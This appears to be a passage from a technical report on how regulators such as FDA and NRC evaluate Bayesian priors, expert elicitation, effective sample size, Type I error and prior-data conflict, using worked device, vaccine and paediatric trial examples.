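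FDA and the sponsor agreed on the weights for these priors in a letter of 28 July 2022, a month after the trial had finished and 13 days before the sponsor locked the database. Agreeing before the lock protected the analysis. But Tu and Ghosh describe no agreement on which prior would take precedence if the two gave different results, so the reviewers had to choose after seeing both. A sponsor with two candidate priors could avoid this by ranking them in the protocol.

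### When the evidence is expert opinion

The sources so far have been measurements or models fitted to measurements, but applicants can also base a prior on what experts believe. In 2010, FDA reported that Bayesian methods are usually less controversial when the prior comes from data such as clinical trials, and can be controversial when it comes mainly from personal opinion. FDA warns that an advisory panel's disagreement with the sponsor's experts could delay or jeopardise approval.

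In the 2026 draft, FDA is somewhat more open to expert opinion. It lists expert guidelines and consensus opinions as possible sources for a prior. It also says that a formal elicitation may help in some cases, provided that the sponsor first consults the agency about its scope and usefulness and fixes the method in advance. But FDA describes a narrow role for the experts, who would help decide how much to borrow from existing data. It does not suggest that a panel's opinion could replace those data.

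Nuclear regulators cannot be so restrictive. A waste repository such as WIPP cannot be tested directly, and the largest earthquakes near a reactor may be too rare to appear in any written record. Expert judgement then has to supply much of the distribution, and regulators focus on how the applicant obtained that judgement.

### How Yucca Mountain's experts were to give their opinions

NRC's staff published their procedure while the Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for spent nuclear fuel. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, also known as NUREG-1563, suggest that the Department consider a formal elicitation when one of four conditions holds on a matter important to compliance:

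- it cannot reasonably obtain data, or the analysis is impractical;
- the uncertainty is large and matters to the result;
- more than one model fits the available data;
- someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough.

The document is guidance, but its authors warn that staff may need more information before accepting an elicitation that skips a step.

Three kinds of expert take part. Normative experts know statistics and how to turn beliefs into probabilities. Generalists understand how the safety assessment will use the answers. These two groups set the criteria for choosing the subject-matter experts, who supply the judgements. Subject-matter experts should have relevant knowledge and a record of applying it, and as a group they should represent a wide range of independent opinion. They must also be willing to disclose any conflicts of interest and to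 let the Department publish their names with their judgements.

Before the elicitation, the organisers break the problem into smaller questions and give every expert the same balanced background material. The experts practise expressing beliefs as probabilities and learn about common biases. The organisers then ask each expert the same questions in private and record the answers and reasons in notes, a transcript or a tape. Afterwards each expert sees the results and may revise them, and the organisers record the reasons for any changes.

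The part of the procedure most useful to a reviewer deals with disagreement among experts. Suppose four geologists estimate the chance that a fault will open a path to the groundwater, and three say 1% while the fourth says 41%. Their average is 11%, which is far from all four estimates. The geometric mean, another common way of combining estimates, is about 2.5%. An applicant could report either number as the panel's view without disclosing that it depended on the fourth geologist and on the choice of average.

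Kotra and colleagues guard against this by requiring the applicant to preserve each expert's opinion, whatever method it uses to combine them. The applicant should explain its choice of method, provide enough records to trace each expert's effect on the combined figure, and show whether the dissenting views would change the repository's design or performance. Experts who disagree widely should comment on one another's views. If they still disagree, the applicant should include each distinct view in the safety analysis or use the extreme views in a sensitivity analysis. The records must also distinguish what an expert stated from any changes an analyst later made, such as smoothing a curve. If new data could change the experts' minds, the applicant should revisit the results and document the update.

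NRC prepared for the review by running its own probability elicitation on future conditions at Yucca Mountain, to learn how best to generate and combine such judgements. *The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program* documents the exercise.

The nine steps do not include scoring the experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know. A regulator can therefore learn how each expert reasoned and how far the experts differed, but not how often each expert is right.

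### Earthquake hazard and the SSHAC process

Kotra and colleagues drew on work by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the nuclear industry and US government agencies set up to improve estimates of earthquake risk. Two large studies in the 1980s had produced very different hazard estimates for the same sites in the eastern United States. The committee traced much of the difference to how the studies had used their experts, and designed a process to avoid the same problem in future studies.

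SSHAC studies have four levels, and the higher levels involve more participants and more outside scrutiny. In a level 3 study, which is typical for a nuclear site, the organisers separate roles that an ordinary expert panel tends to mix. Resource experts present data. Proponents argue for particular models in open workshops, where others can challenge them. A team of evaluators then weighs the models and builds the final distribution. A peer review panel follows the work from the start, so it can object while the team can still make changes.

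The evaluators' task is to represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations, with more weight on the better-supported ones. They usually use a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible model or value with a weight. A minority view stays visible as a branch with a small weight. A reviewer can read the reasons for that weight and recalculate the hazard with a different one.

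NUREG-1563 preserves disagreement by recording what each expert believes, so one expert with unusual views can shift the panel's average a lot. SSHAC limits that effect by having evaluators judge how much support each view deserves. This gives the evaluators a great deal of power, so their selection and independence matter at least as much as those of the experts they hear from.

### Should regulators accept only priors based on data?

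Some regulators' staff and statisticians are uneasy about opinion in any form, and their worries add up to an argument for excluding it:

1. When harm is rare, the prior can decide the result of a safety analysis.
2. A regulator should let something decide the result only if an outsider can check it.
3. An outsider can check data against the original records, but cannot check an opinion in this way.
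4. Applicants choose the experts, and have an interest in choosing optimistic ones.
5. An applicant that may submit opinions has less reason to pay for tests.
6. Regulators should therefore accept only priors that rest on data.

The first premise is right, as the device example showed. The fourth and fifth have a basis in past criticism of the Department of Energy. According to Kotra and colleagues, critics faulted the Department for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors as experts. NRC's staff had also complained that the Department's plan for studying Yucca Mountain relied too heavily on elicitation in place of measurement, and worried that judgement could become an excuse not to gather data.

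A more theoretical objection is that subjective priors are incoherent, which Gelman and Yao (2020) list among the unsolved problems of Bayesian analysis in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*. But their list also includes the terrible inferences that flat or weak priors can produce, so a regulator who rejects priors based on opinion cannot assume that a vague prior is the safe alternative.

The third premise is only partly true. An outsider cannot verify a belief, but can check whether the expert knew the relevant studies, whether the expert's reasons support the number, and whether other experts disagreed. The premise also draws too sharp a line between data and opinion. In the linagliptin analysis, the sitagliptin trials were data, but treating sitagliptin as a fair guide to linagliptin was a judgement, and so was the weight FDA and the company agreed on. A rule against opinion would leave such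 judgements in place and might encourage applicants to present them as findings.

The strongest reply to the argument is that some cases lack adequate data. No experiment can reveal the climate over Yucca Mountain thousands of years from now. If the regulator bars expert judgement there, the applicant can use a vague prior, with the problems already described, or a default value, which some other expert must have chosen. The regulator could also refuse to decide, but then the spent fuel stays in surface storage, and somebody would have to estimate the risks of that too.

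These cases do not justify expert priors everywhere, because the fifth premise still applies wherever an applicant could run a test but would rather not. Kotra and colleagues address it by accepting judgement only after the applicant has thoroughly considered other ways of getting the information and found them impractical. EPA's rule for the New Mexico repository takes the same approach. Under this approach, a drug company that could enrol 50 more patients would have little justification for relying on a panel's opinion of what those patients would show. An applicant that cannot get the data would have to show why, and then disclose its experts' names, reasons and disagreements as fully as it would disclose the results of a trial.

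## Measuring how much the prior contributes

An applicant can have good grounds for a prior and still rely on it too heavily, so in its 2026 draft FDA recommends that sponsors separately document the prior's influence. The simplest measure it lists is the estimate that the prior alone would give, usually the prior's mean. In the earlier device example, the manufacturer's prior, Beta(0.5, 499.5), gives the claim a 68% probability before any testing, because most of its weight is on very low failure rates, with a long tail of higher ones. But its mean is exactly 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the limit in the claim, so a reviewer who saw only the mean would think the prior was neutral.

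### Two ways to count the tests in a prior

The usual way to find the effective sample size (ESS) of a beta prior is to add its two parameters, which Ji describes as pseudo-counts. By this method, the manufacturer's prior has an ESS of 0.5 + 499.5 = 500 tests. For a gamma prior on a rate over time, the ESS is the second parameter, which represents the imaginary exposure.

Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, give one reason for counting this way. The posterior mean averages the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted by the ESS and the number of real tests respectively. In the device example, that is (500 × 0.001 + 200 × 0) / 700, or about 0.0007.

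A prior's effective sample size (ESS) is often much smaller than the number of people in the old studies. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis that gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6. The placebo group could be this small because the investigators borrowed data from 513 placebo patients in eight earlier trials. Response rates in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%, which made it hard to predict the rate in the next trial, and Neuenschwander and colleagues put the prior's ESS at about 36. The ESS can also exceed the number of old patients, which FDA notes may happen when outcomes vary more in the new population than in the old one.

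For devices, FDA gives a different formula in its 2010 guidance:

ESS = n × V1 / V2

The effective sample size (ESS) is n × V1/V2, where n is the number of patients in the new trial. V1 is the variance of the quantity of interest after the trial with a non-informative prior, and V2 is its variance with the proposed informative prior. If borrowing halves the variance, the ESS is twice n. FDA interprets ESS − n as the number of patients "borrowed".

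The variance of Beta(a, b) is ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)), so the calculation for the device takes three steps.

1. With the reference prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), 200 clean tests give Beta(0.5, 200.5), so V1 is 0.0000123.
2. With the manufacturer's prior they give Beta(0.5, 699.5), so V2 is 0.00000102.
3. The ratio is about 12.06, so the ESS is about 2,413 tests. Subtracting the 200 real ones leaves about 2,200.

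One prior is therefore worth either 500 tests or 2,200, and both figures follow from recognised methods.

### Why the answers differ when failures are rare

For a small failure rate, the variance is roughly the estimated rate divided by the number of tests, real and imaginary. The manufacturer's prior raises the number of tests from 201 to 700 and lowers the estimated rate from 0.25% to 0.07%, because the extra 499 tests add no failures. Each change reduces the variance by a factor of about 3.5, so together they reduce it by a factor of about 12. FDA's formula treats the whole reduction as if it came from additional tests.

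This problem mostly disappears for common events. If a device failed 60 times in 200 tests and the prior was Beta(150, 350), the formula would give 495 borrowed tests, close to the pseudo-count of 500. The prior and the data both give a rate of 30%, so borrowing doesn't change the estimate and reduces the variance only by adding tests. When the measurements and the prior are both normally distributed, the variance ratio gives the same answer as the method Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer, according to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*.

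The better figure for the device is 500, because the manufacturer would have needed 499 more clean tests to reach the same posterior if it had started from the reference prior.

For many priors, an analyst can't find the effective sample size by simply adding up parameters, so statisticians have proposed more general methods. In *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, Morita, Thall and Müller (2008) start with a very vague prior that has the same mean as the actual one, and update it with imaginary samples of different sizes. The effective sample size is the size at which the updated distribution best matches the actual prior. They judge the match by comparing the curvature of the logarithm of each density at the shared mean, which measures how sharply peaked the density is.

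Neuenschwander and colleagues average over the whole prior instead:

ESS = average over the prior of [information in the prior at θ / information in one observation at θ]

Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, is a standard measure of how much a single observation should reveal about the parameter θ. The curvature of the log prior density measures the prior's information in the same way.

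They also propose a test for any definition of ESS. If an analyst simulates N observations from the prior and updates the prior with them, the ESS should rise by N on average. Of the methods they examined, only their own passes. In one example with a heavy-tailed prior, a variance ratio gave an ESS of 33, their method gave 67 and the method of Morita and colleagues gave 133. When the analyst updated the prior with 1,000 simulated observations and subtracted 1,000 from the resulting ESS, all three methods gave between 67 and 70, which is good evidence that 67 was the right ESS for the original prior.

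The table applies these methods to the manufacturer's prior. Some rows use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a common scale for analysing probabilities.

| Method | Number of tests the prior is worth |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 500 |
| Morita and colleagues | 500 |
| Neuenschwander and colleagues, on the log-odds | 500 |
| Neuenschwander and colleagues, on the probability p | undefined |
| FDA formula on p, reference prior Beta(0.5, 0.5) | about 2,200 |
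| FDA formula on p, flat prior Beta(1, 1) | about 4,600 |
| FDA formula on the log-odds, reference prior Beta(0.5, 0.5) | about 0.1 |

The last row is the strangest. Switching between the manufacturer's prior and the reference prior moves the probability of the claim from 47% to 76% but hardly changes the variance of the log-odds. When failures are rare, that variance depends almost entirely on the number of failures counted, including those the prior adds, and both priors add half a failure. An applicant who wanted to play down its prior could therefore apply FDA's formula to the log-odds and report that it had borrowed a tenth of a test.

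Working on the log-odds scale is common and respectable. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, a paper on very rare diseases, defines effective sample size on that scale by comparing the prior's variance with the Fisher information expected from a trial. By that definition, the manufacturer's prior has an effective sample size of about 200 tests.

The method of Neuenschwander and colleagues also depends on the scale. On the probability scale, it is undefined if either beta parameter is below 1, and it gives Beta(1, 499) an ESS of 1, although the pseudo-count is 500.

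### What a rule on ESS has to specify

FDA's 2010 guidance warns that if the number of borrowed patients exceeds the number in the trial, the prior may be too informative and the sponsor may need to weaken it. The manufacturer's prior triggers this warning by either count, since both 500 and 2,200 exceed the trial's 200. If the manufacturer had run 1,000 clean tests, the pseudo-count would still be 500 but FDA's formula would give about 1,240, so only FDA's formula would trigger the warning. In the linagliptin analysis, the model's prediction counted for about 51 patients per group in a trial with roughly 53 per group, so a small change in method could have triggered the warning.

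In its 2026 draft, FDA adds citations to three papers on effective sample size (ESS), including those by Morita and colleagues and by Neuenschwander and colleagues, but does not choose a method. It also suggests dividing the prior's ESS by the planned size of the trial, or by the sum of the two. Calculated with pseudo-counts, the ESS of the manufacturer's prior is 2.5 times the size of the test programme, so the prior supplies 71% of the total information. With FDA's older formula, it would supply about 92%.

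FDA also wants the ESS for the entire plausible range of trial results, with summaries such as the maximum and the mean, because some priors lose weight when the new data disagree with them. *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing* (2026) reports simulations of borrowing from a phase 2 trial in which the ESS was highest when the phase 2 and phase 3 results for the drug matched, and fell to about zero, or slightly below, in several cases where they differed. Reporting only the maximum would exaggerate the borrowing in those cases, and reporting only the mean could hide how much a sponsor would borrow when the results were similar.

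For priors whose effective sample size (ESS) changes with the data, FDA recommends recalculating the ESS after the trial. In an example from *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), one such prior, a mixture prior, started with an ESS of 227. After ten observations, the posterior had an ESS of 285, an increase of 58, so the new observations had also increased the weight of the old data.

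*Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior-likelihood discordance* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2021) goes further and defines a prior's sample size as the number of extra observations that would improve the estimate, on average, as much as the prior does. For a normal prior nominally worth 500 observations and a trial of 200, the formula gives about 889 if the prior's mean is exactly right, 500 if the mean is off by one prior standard deviation, and zero if it is off by about 2.8. Beyond that the sample size is negative, because the analyst would do better without the prior. The figure depends on the unknown true value and has to be estimated from the data, so it is better suited to a final report than to a protocol.

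Reimherr and colleagues also explain that every such measure needs a baseline prior because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Changing the baseline from Beta(0.5, 0.5) to Beta(1, 1) doubled the number of borrowed tests in the table above.

For two applicants' figures to be comparable, then, a rule would have to fix:

- the method;
- the quantity and its scale, such as p or its log-odds;
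- the reference prior, if the method uses one;
- the trial results for which the applicant calculates the ESS, and whether it does so before or after the trial;
- the unit, since a count of patients, a count of events and a length of exposure are not interchangeable.

The measured contribution can depend even on how the analyst writes down the prior. Neuenschwander and colleagues approximated the prior in the secukinumab trial with one, two or three beta distributions. The Morita method gave effective sample sizes of 26, 57 and 91 patients respectively, although the fit hardly changed between two distributions and three. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) reports that this method tends to give high values for mixtures, while matching the mean and variance to a single standard distribution tends to give low ones. An applicant with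 access to both methods could choose the more convenient figure, unless the regulator had already specified which method to use.

### A vaccine prior worth less than two cases

The prior had only a slight influence, by any measure, in the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine. The analysis estimated θ, the probability that a person who caught covid was in the vaccine group. If the groups are the same size, θ is 0.5 for an ineffective vaccine and 0 for a perfect one. Vaccine efficacy, the proportional reduction in risk, is (1 − 2θ) / (1 − θ).

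The prior for θ was Beta(0.700102, 1). Senn (2021) notes that the first parameter is given to six significant figures even though the distribution is not very informative. He suggests that the statisticians began with the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and adjusted it because they wanted to show an efficacy above 30%. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since an efficacy of 30% corresponds to a θ of 0.41176, which is exactly the mean of Beta(0.7, 1). Rounding that mean to 0.4118 before solving for the parameter gives 0.700102.

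The prior's pseudo-counts add up to 1.7 cases. *pfizer script*, a university teaching script, uses the trial's counts of 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the prior supplies 1% of the information. The posterior is Beta(8.700102, 163), and its mean corresponds to an efficacy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% under a flat prior and 94.8% under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. The probability that efficacy exceeds 30% rises from 54% under the prior to more than 99.99% under the posterior.

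The prior's 1.7 observations are cases of covid, so the right comparison is with the trial's 170 cases rather than its more than 43,000 participants.

A prior with a tiny ESS can still change the result considerably. In the device example, Beta(0.700102, 1) would give the claim a probability of 33% after 200 clean tests, compared with 47% for Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 18% for the flat prior. Each of these priors is worth at most two tests. The results differ because the priors contain 0.7, 0.5 and 1 imaginary failures respectively, and the real tests produced no failures to outweigh them. When harm is rare, an applicant should report the imaginary failures separately from the imaginary tests.

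### How likely was the claim before the trial?

ESS measures how much information a prior contains, but not whether that information supports the claim the applicant wants to establish. Beta(5, 495) and the manufacturer's prior have the same pseudo-count, but before testing the first gives the claim a probability of about 0.02% and the second gives it 68%. A regulator therefore also needs the prior probability of the claim.

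In its 2010 guidance, FDA recommends that sponsors using an informative prior calculate the prior probability of the study claim, which they can do by running their analysis program with no new data. FDA says this probability should not be too high, and that it should be lower than the posterior probability the trial needs for success. Beyond that, FDA sets the limit case by case, weighing how informative the prior is against the efficiency gained by borrowing.

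If the prior probability is too high, FDA suggests assuming that results vary more from study to study, which gives the old studies less weight. The sponsor can keep raising the minimum assumed variation until the prior probability falls to an acceptable level. This works best with three or more studies. With only one old study and the new one, there is little information about how much results vary between studies, so the sponsor has to supply a fairly precise assumption.

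FDA's advice to keep the prior probability of a claim below the success threshold rules out trials that have succeeded before they start, but it still allows the prior to supply most of the required probability. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the manufacturer uses the prior Beta(0.5, 1720.5). Before any tests, the claim has a probability of about 93.6%, so the prior follows the advice. After 200 clean tests, the posterior is Beta(0.5, 1920.5) and the probability is 95.0%, so the device passes. The tests contributed less than one and a half percentage points.

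A single failure would cut the probability to about 72%, and the device would not pass. But 200 tests are too few to produce a failure reliably, since a device that just misses the claim has an 82% chance of completing them without one.

ESS would show how strong this prior is. By pseudo-counts, it is worth 1,721 tests, more than eight times the 200 the manufacturer ran, so a reviewer who asked for both measures would not need to rely on the threshold. A regulator could also ask how much the data changed the odds. Here they rise from about 14.7:1 to 19:1, a factor of only 1.3. FDA describes this factor, known as the Bayes factor, as a way to compare statistical models, but does not ask for it as a measure of the prior's influence. It would need careful interpretation because it also depends on the prior. Under the reference prior, the same 200 tests multiply the odds by about 44.

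### The dispute over the Type I error rate

In its 2010 guidance, FDA asks sponsors of Bayesian device trials for the Type I error rate, which conventional trials limit, and for a table showing the chance of success under various true values and sample sizes. To find the error rate, the analyst assumes that the product just misses the standard and calculates how often it would pass anyway. FDA accepts that a higher rate may be appropriate when good prior information supports the device.

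With the prior Beta(0.5, 1720.5) and a threshold of 95%, the manufacturer's design has a Type I error rate of 82%, because the device passes whenever it completes 200 tests without a failure. This error rate would alarm a reviewer who had been reassured by the prior probability of 93.6%.

If the rate is too high, FDA suggests that the sponsor raise the success threshold, enlarge the trial, discount the old data or cap the number of borrowed patients. It also suggests changing how the sponsor calculates the rate, for example by averaging it over all the unacceptable values in proportion to their prior probability. For the manufacturer, averaging would reduce the reported rate from 82% to about 74% without changing the trial. A reviewer should therefore ask for the rate at the borderline value whatever else the sponsor reports.

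In the 2026 draft, FDA recommends against using the Type I error rate to measure how much a sponsor has borrowed. It still expects the rate in designs that sponsors calibrate to it, such as adaptive trials with a vague prior. For borrowing it gives two reasons:

1. A sponsor that borrows assumes the old evidence is relevant. It is inconsistent to adopt a prior that expects an effect and then judge it by what happens if there is none.
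2. Dynamic methods borrow less when the new data disagree with the old. If the drug does nothing, the results will usually look unlike the prior, so the method will borrow little and limit any increase in the error rate.

The first reason is a weak argument against reporting the rate. A prior seldom rules out failure. Even Beta(0.5, 1720.5) leaves a 6% chance that the device misses its target, so it is consistent to ask how the design would perform in that case. FDA makes a similar request elsewhere in the draft, telling sponsors to simulate conflict between prior and data under a range of effects, including no effect. The share of the no-effect trials that succeed is the Type I error rate. The first reason is a stronger argument against a fixed limit of 2.5%, which gives the sponsor no credit for relevant evidence.

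*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) includes an example that tests the second reason. A trial enrols 40 children with a tumour, and the treatment would be of no interest if their response rate were 20% or less. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. The children's trial succeeds if the probability that their response rate exceeds 20% is at least 95%. In the table, power is the chance of success if the children's true response rate is 30%, the rate seen in the adults.

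| Use of the adult data | Responders needed among 40 children | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Fixed at half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Weight adapts to agreement with the children's data | 11 | 16% | 69% |

The adaptive method has the highest error rate. It borrows the adult data at full strength whenever 9 to 16 children respond, a range that includes all the results on which the decision depends. FDA's second reason holds when the prior is far from the value at which the product fails. When the two are close, as 30% and 20% are in a trial of this size, a dynamic method may not detect the conflict. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues chose the adult result to show the problem most clearly, so the increase in the error rate would often be smaller.

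A better reason not to use the Type I error rate as a measure of borrowing is that it depends on the success threshold as well as the prior. The manufacturer's original prior, Beta(0.5, 499.5), is worth 500 tests whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it gives a Type I error rate of zero, because even a perfect record reaches only 76%. With a threshold of 65%, the rate is 82%.

### Why strict control cancels the benefit of borrowing

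Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that, in most standard trials, borrowing external information does not increase power if the sponsor keeps the Type I error rate at 5% by requiring a higher posterior probability.

1. By the time the new trial starts, the old data are fixed. Any rule for combining old and new data is therefore a rule about the new data alone, such as "succeed if at least 11 children respond".
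2. For many common designs there is a uniformly most powerful test. Among all rules that keep the error rate within the limit, it has the highest chance of detecting a real effect, whatever the size of that effect.
3. A borrowing rule that respects the limit is one of those rules, so it cannot have more power than this test.

In the children's trial, the best rule at the 5% level requires 13 responders. Raising the threshold from 95% to 97% for the half-weight prior, or to 99% for the adaptive one, returns the requirement to 13 and the power to 42%. The adult data then make no difference to the decision. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also construct an artificial method that borrows only when the two response rates are identical. Under that method, at a limit of 5%, the treatment would succeed with 12 responders and fail with 13.

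The same holds for the device. To keep the error rate at 5%, the manufacturer would need 2,995 clean tests. With only 200, its submission would have to fail even if every test were clean, whatever prior it used.

The proof requires a uniformly most powerful test, or at least one that is most powerful among unbiased tests. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once, can be an exception. All their data are new, and no single test is best against every pattern of effects, so sharing information between diseases can increase power. But most borrowing methods are not designed to control the error rate, and the paper suggests that sponsors who need strict control may do better with a conventional multiple-testing procedure.

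Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend giving up strict control of the Type I error rate, rather than borrowing, when relevant outside data exist. They argue that the main question is whether the prior deserves trust. *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, takes this position for the TIGRIS trial, which borrows from an earlier trial of the same treatment. The article concedes that the error rate will exceed 5%, and that the prior would have no advantage if strict control were the main concern. According to Ji, the statistician Frank Harrell objects more broadly to tying Bayesian decisions to Type I error, because decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the results.

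Others look for a compromise. In *Opportunities and Challenges of using Bayesian Methods to support Regulatory Decision Making*, slides for an EMA workshop, Best, Bratton and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the maximum error rate only over a plausible range of values. Within that range, borrowing can have more power than a conventional test with the same maximum error rate. But the plausible range comes from the historical data, so this approach relies on evidence whose relevance is in question. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) tie the permitted increase in the error rate to the observed conflict between old and new data.

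For designs without a limit on Type I error, FDA suggests other measures, such as the proportion of successful trials in which the product really works, but the results depend on the prior used to simulate the trials. If the manufacturer used Beta(0.5, 1720.5), it would find that 95% of the devices that pass meet the target, compared with 47% under the reference prior. FDA advises sponsors to try several priors in these simulations, including pessimistic ones.

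Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, offer a comparison that is easier to interpret. They set a test without borrowing to the same Type I error rate as the borrowing design, then compare the power of the two. In the children's trial, the adaptive design has exactly the same error rate and power as a design that ignores the adults and requires 11 responders. The prior lowers the requirement from 13 responders to 11. A clinician unfamiliar with beta distributions can judge whether 12 responses among 40 adults justify that reduction.

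## When the prior and the data disagree

An applicant can justify its prior, report its weight and then collect data that conflict with it. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the data in the same way whether or not they agree. Suppose the manufacturer in the device example sees two failures in its 200 tests. The observed failure rate is 1%, ten times the prior's average of 0.1%. The update gives Beta(2.5, 697.5), with an average of 0.36%. Someone who saw only that last figure would not know that it lies between two conflicting estimates.

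FDA calls disagreement between the prior and the data "prior-data conflict" and asks sponsors to plan for it before the trial and assess it afterwards. Nuclear analysts have a similar check for when a plant's own record differs from the industry's.

### How to measure surprise

The usual check, proposed by the statistician George Box in 1980, compares the observed data with the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result if the prior were right. FDA takes its formal definition of conflict from Evans and Moshonov's *Checking for prior-data conflict* (2006), which measures conflict by the total probability of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. A small total means that the data are surprising under the prior.

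For a beta prior and n tests, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tests out of n, and B is the beta function. The formula averages the chance of k failures over every possible failure rate, weighted by the prior. For the manufacturer's prior, Beta(0.5, 499.5), and 200 tests, the calculation takes three steps.

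1. The probability of no failures is 84.5%. When a is 0.5, this is close to the square root of b / (b + n), which can be checked by hand.
2. Multiplying by 200 × 0.5 / 698.5 gives the probability of exactly one failure, 12.1%.
3. Subtracting from 100% leaves 15.5% for one or more failures and 3.4% for two or more.

Higher failure counts are less probable, so "at least as surprising" here means "at least as many failures". Analysts often treat a probability below 5% as a warning, though the threshold is only a convention. By this rule, two failures conflict with the manufacturer's prior, but one does not.

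### What a clean record cannot show

A record without failures gets the best possible score. It is the most probable single result under this prior, so every possible result is at least as surprising, and their probabilities add up to 100%. The same is true under the more confident prior from the last section, Beta(0.5, 1720.5), which brought the device to within a point and a half of its pass mark before testing. Two hundred tests without a failure therefore get a perfect score under both priors, and would even if both were far too optimistic.

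The table shows how often the check would catch a device that is worse than the manufacturer claims.

| True failure rate | Chance of 200 clean tests | Chance of two or more failures, which would signal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (just misses the claim) | 82% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 26% |
| 1% | 13% | 60% |
| 2% | 2% | 91% |

A device that fails five times as often as the claim allows is more likely to produce a clean record than a warning. More testing improves detection slowly. With 1,000 tests, the check would signal conflict only at five or more failures, which this device would produce 56% of the time.

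Finding no prior-data conflict is weak evidence for an optimistic prior about a rare harm. An applicant that reports no conflict should also report how often its check for conflict would have detected a prior that was wrong by a factor of, for example, five.

### What FDA asks for before and after the trial

The simulations that FDA recommends at the design stage should cover every plausible degree of conflict. The sponsor should discuss the results when it justifies the prior, and explain in the protocol how the analysis will handle a conflict. The table above is a small example of such simulations, but it tests only the check, not the final decision.

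After the trial, the sponsor should assess prior-data conflict in its study report and compare the model's predictions with the actual data. FDA does not specify a measure of conflict, a threshold or a response, so a sponsor could wait until it has the data and then pick the measure that gives the most favorable result. To prevent this, a protocol would have to specify the measure, the result that counts as a conflict and what the sponsor will do about it.

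### Discounting that ignores the new data

Sponsors can also discount the old evidence to limit the effect of a conflict. FDA asks them to describe the method and justify any setting that affects how much they borrow. It divides most methods into static ones, which borrow the same amount whatever the trial finds, and dynamic ones, which borrow less when old and new data disagree.

The best-known static method is the power prior, in which the sponsor raises the likelihood of the old data to a fixed power between 0 and 1. At a power of 1, a patient in the old study counts as much as a patient in the new one, and at 0 the old study counts for nothing.

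In the device example, the older model's record adds 499 clean tests to the reference prior. With a power of 0.5, it adds half as many, which makes the prior Beta(0.5, 250). After 200 clean tests, the claim has a probability of 66%, compared with 76% at full strength. The discount is easy to explain, and a reviewer can check it with one multiplication. But the analysis would add the same 249.5 clean tests from the older model even if the new device failed twice or ten times.

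### Discounting that responds to the new data

Several dynamic methods discount the old data according to how much they disagree with the new data. Commensurate priors and supervised power priors reduce borrowing as the gap between the old and new averages grows. With an elastic prior, the sponsor scores how well the two sets of data agree, then chooses a function that converts the score into a degree of borrowing. FDA points out that the freedom to choose this function makes any particular choice harder to justify.

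Hierarchical models take a different approach. The analyst treats the true effects in several groups or studies as draws from one common distribution, and the spread of that distribution controls the borrowing. In the simplest version, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. The weight on its own result is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ (tau) is the spread of true effects between groups and s is the standard error of the group's result.

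Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points in one group and by 4 points overall, and the standard error in that group is 4. If τ is 2, the group's own result gets a weight of 20% and the estimate is 5.2 points. If τ is 8, the weight is 80% and the estimate is 8.8 points. A model that estimates τ from the data borrows less from the other groups when the groups differ widely, but with only two or three groups, the sponsor's assumption about τ largely determines the estimate.

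FDA gives the example of a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, where a hierarchical model helped clarify whether the drug's effect differed between Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world. The proposed trial in a rare childhood epilepsy would use a hierarchical model to borrow information from earlier trials in other types of epilepsy.

### A mixture prior at work

A mixture prior is the simplest dynamic method to program. The sponsor combines an informative prior with a vague one, using weights that add up to 1. FDA allows sponsors to interpret the weight on the informative prior as the probability that the old data apply to the new case. Bayesian updating then revises that probability using the new results.

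Suppose the manufacturer is 80% sure that the older model's record applies. It gives a weight of 0.8 to Beta(0.5, 499.5) and 0.2 to the reference prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), then sees two failures in 200 tests.

1. Under the older model's prior, exactly two failures had a probability of 2.59%. Under the reference prior they had a probability of 1.50%.
2. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.8 × 2.59% = 2.07% and 0.2 × 1.50% = 0.30%.
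3. The new weight on the older model's record is 2.07 / (2.07 + 0.30), or 87%.

The predictive check shows that two failures in 200 conflict with the older model's record, yet the updated mixture gives that record more weight than before. This happens because the update only compares the two priors with each other. The reference prior spreads its probability over every failure rate up to 100%, so two failures in 200 were even less probable under it than under the older model's record.

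A more realistic alternative, Beta(0.5, 49.5), works better. It replaces the reference prior in the last column of the table and has an average failure rate of 1%, roughly ten times that of the older model.

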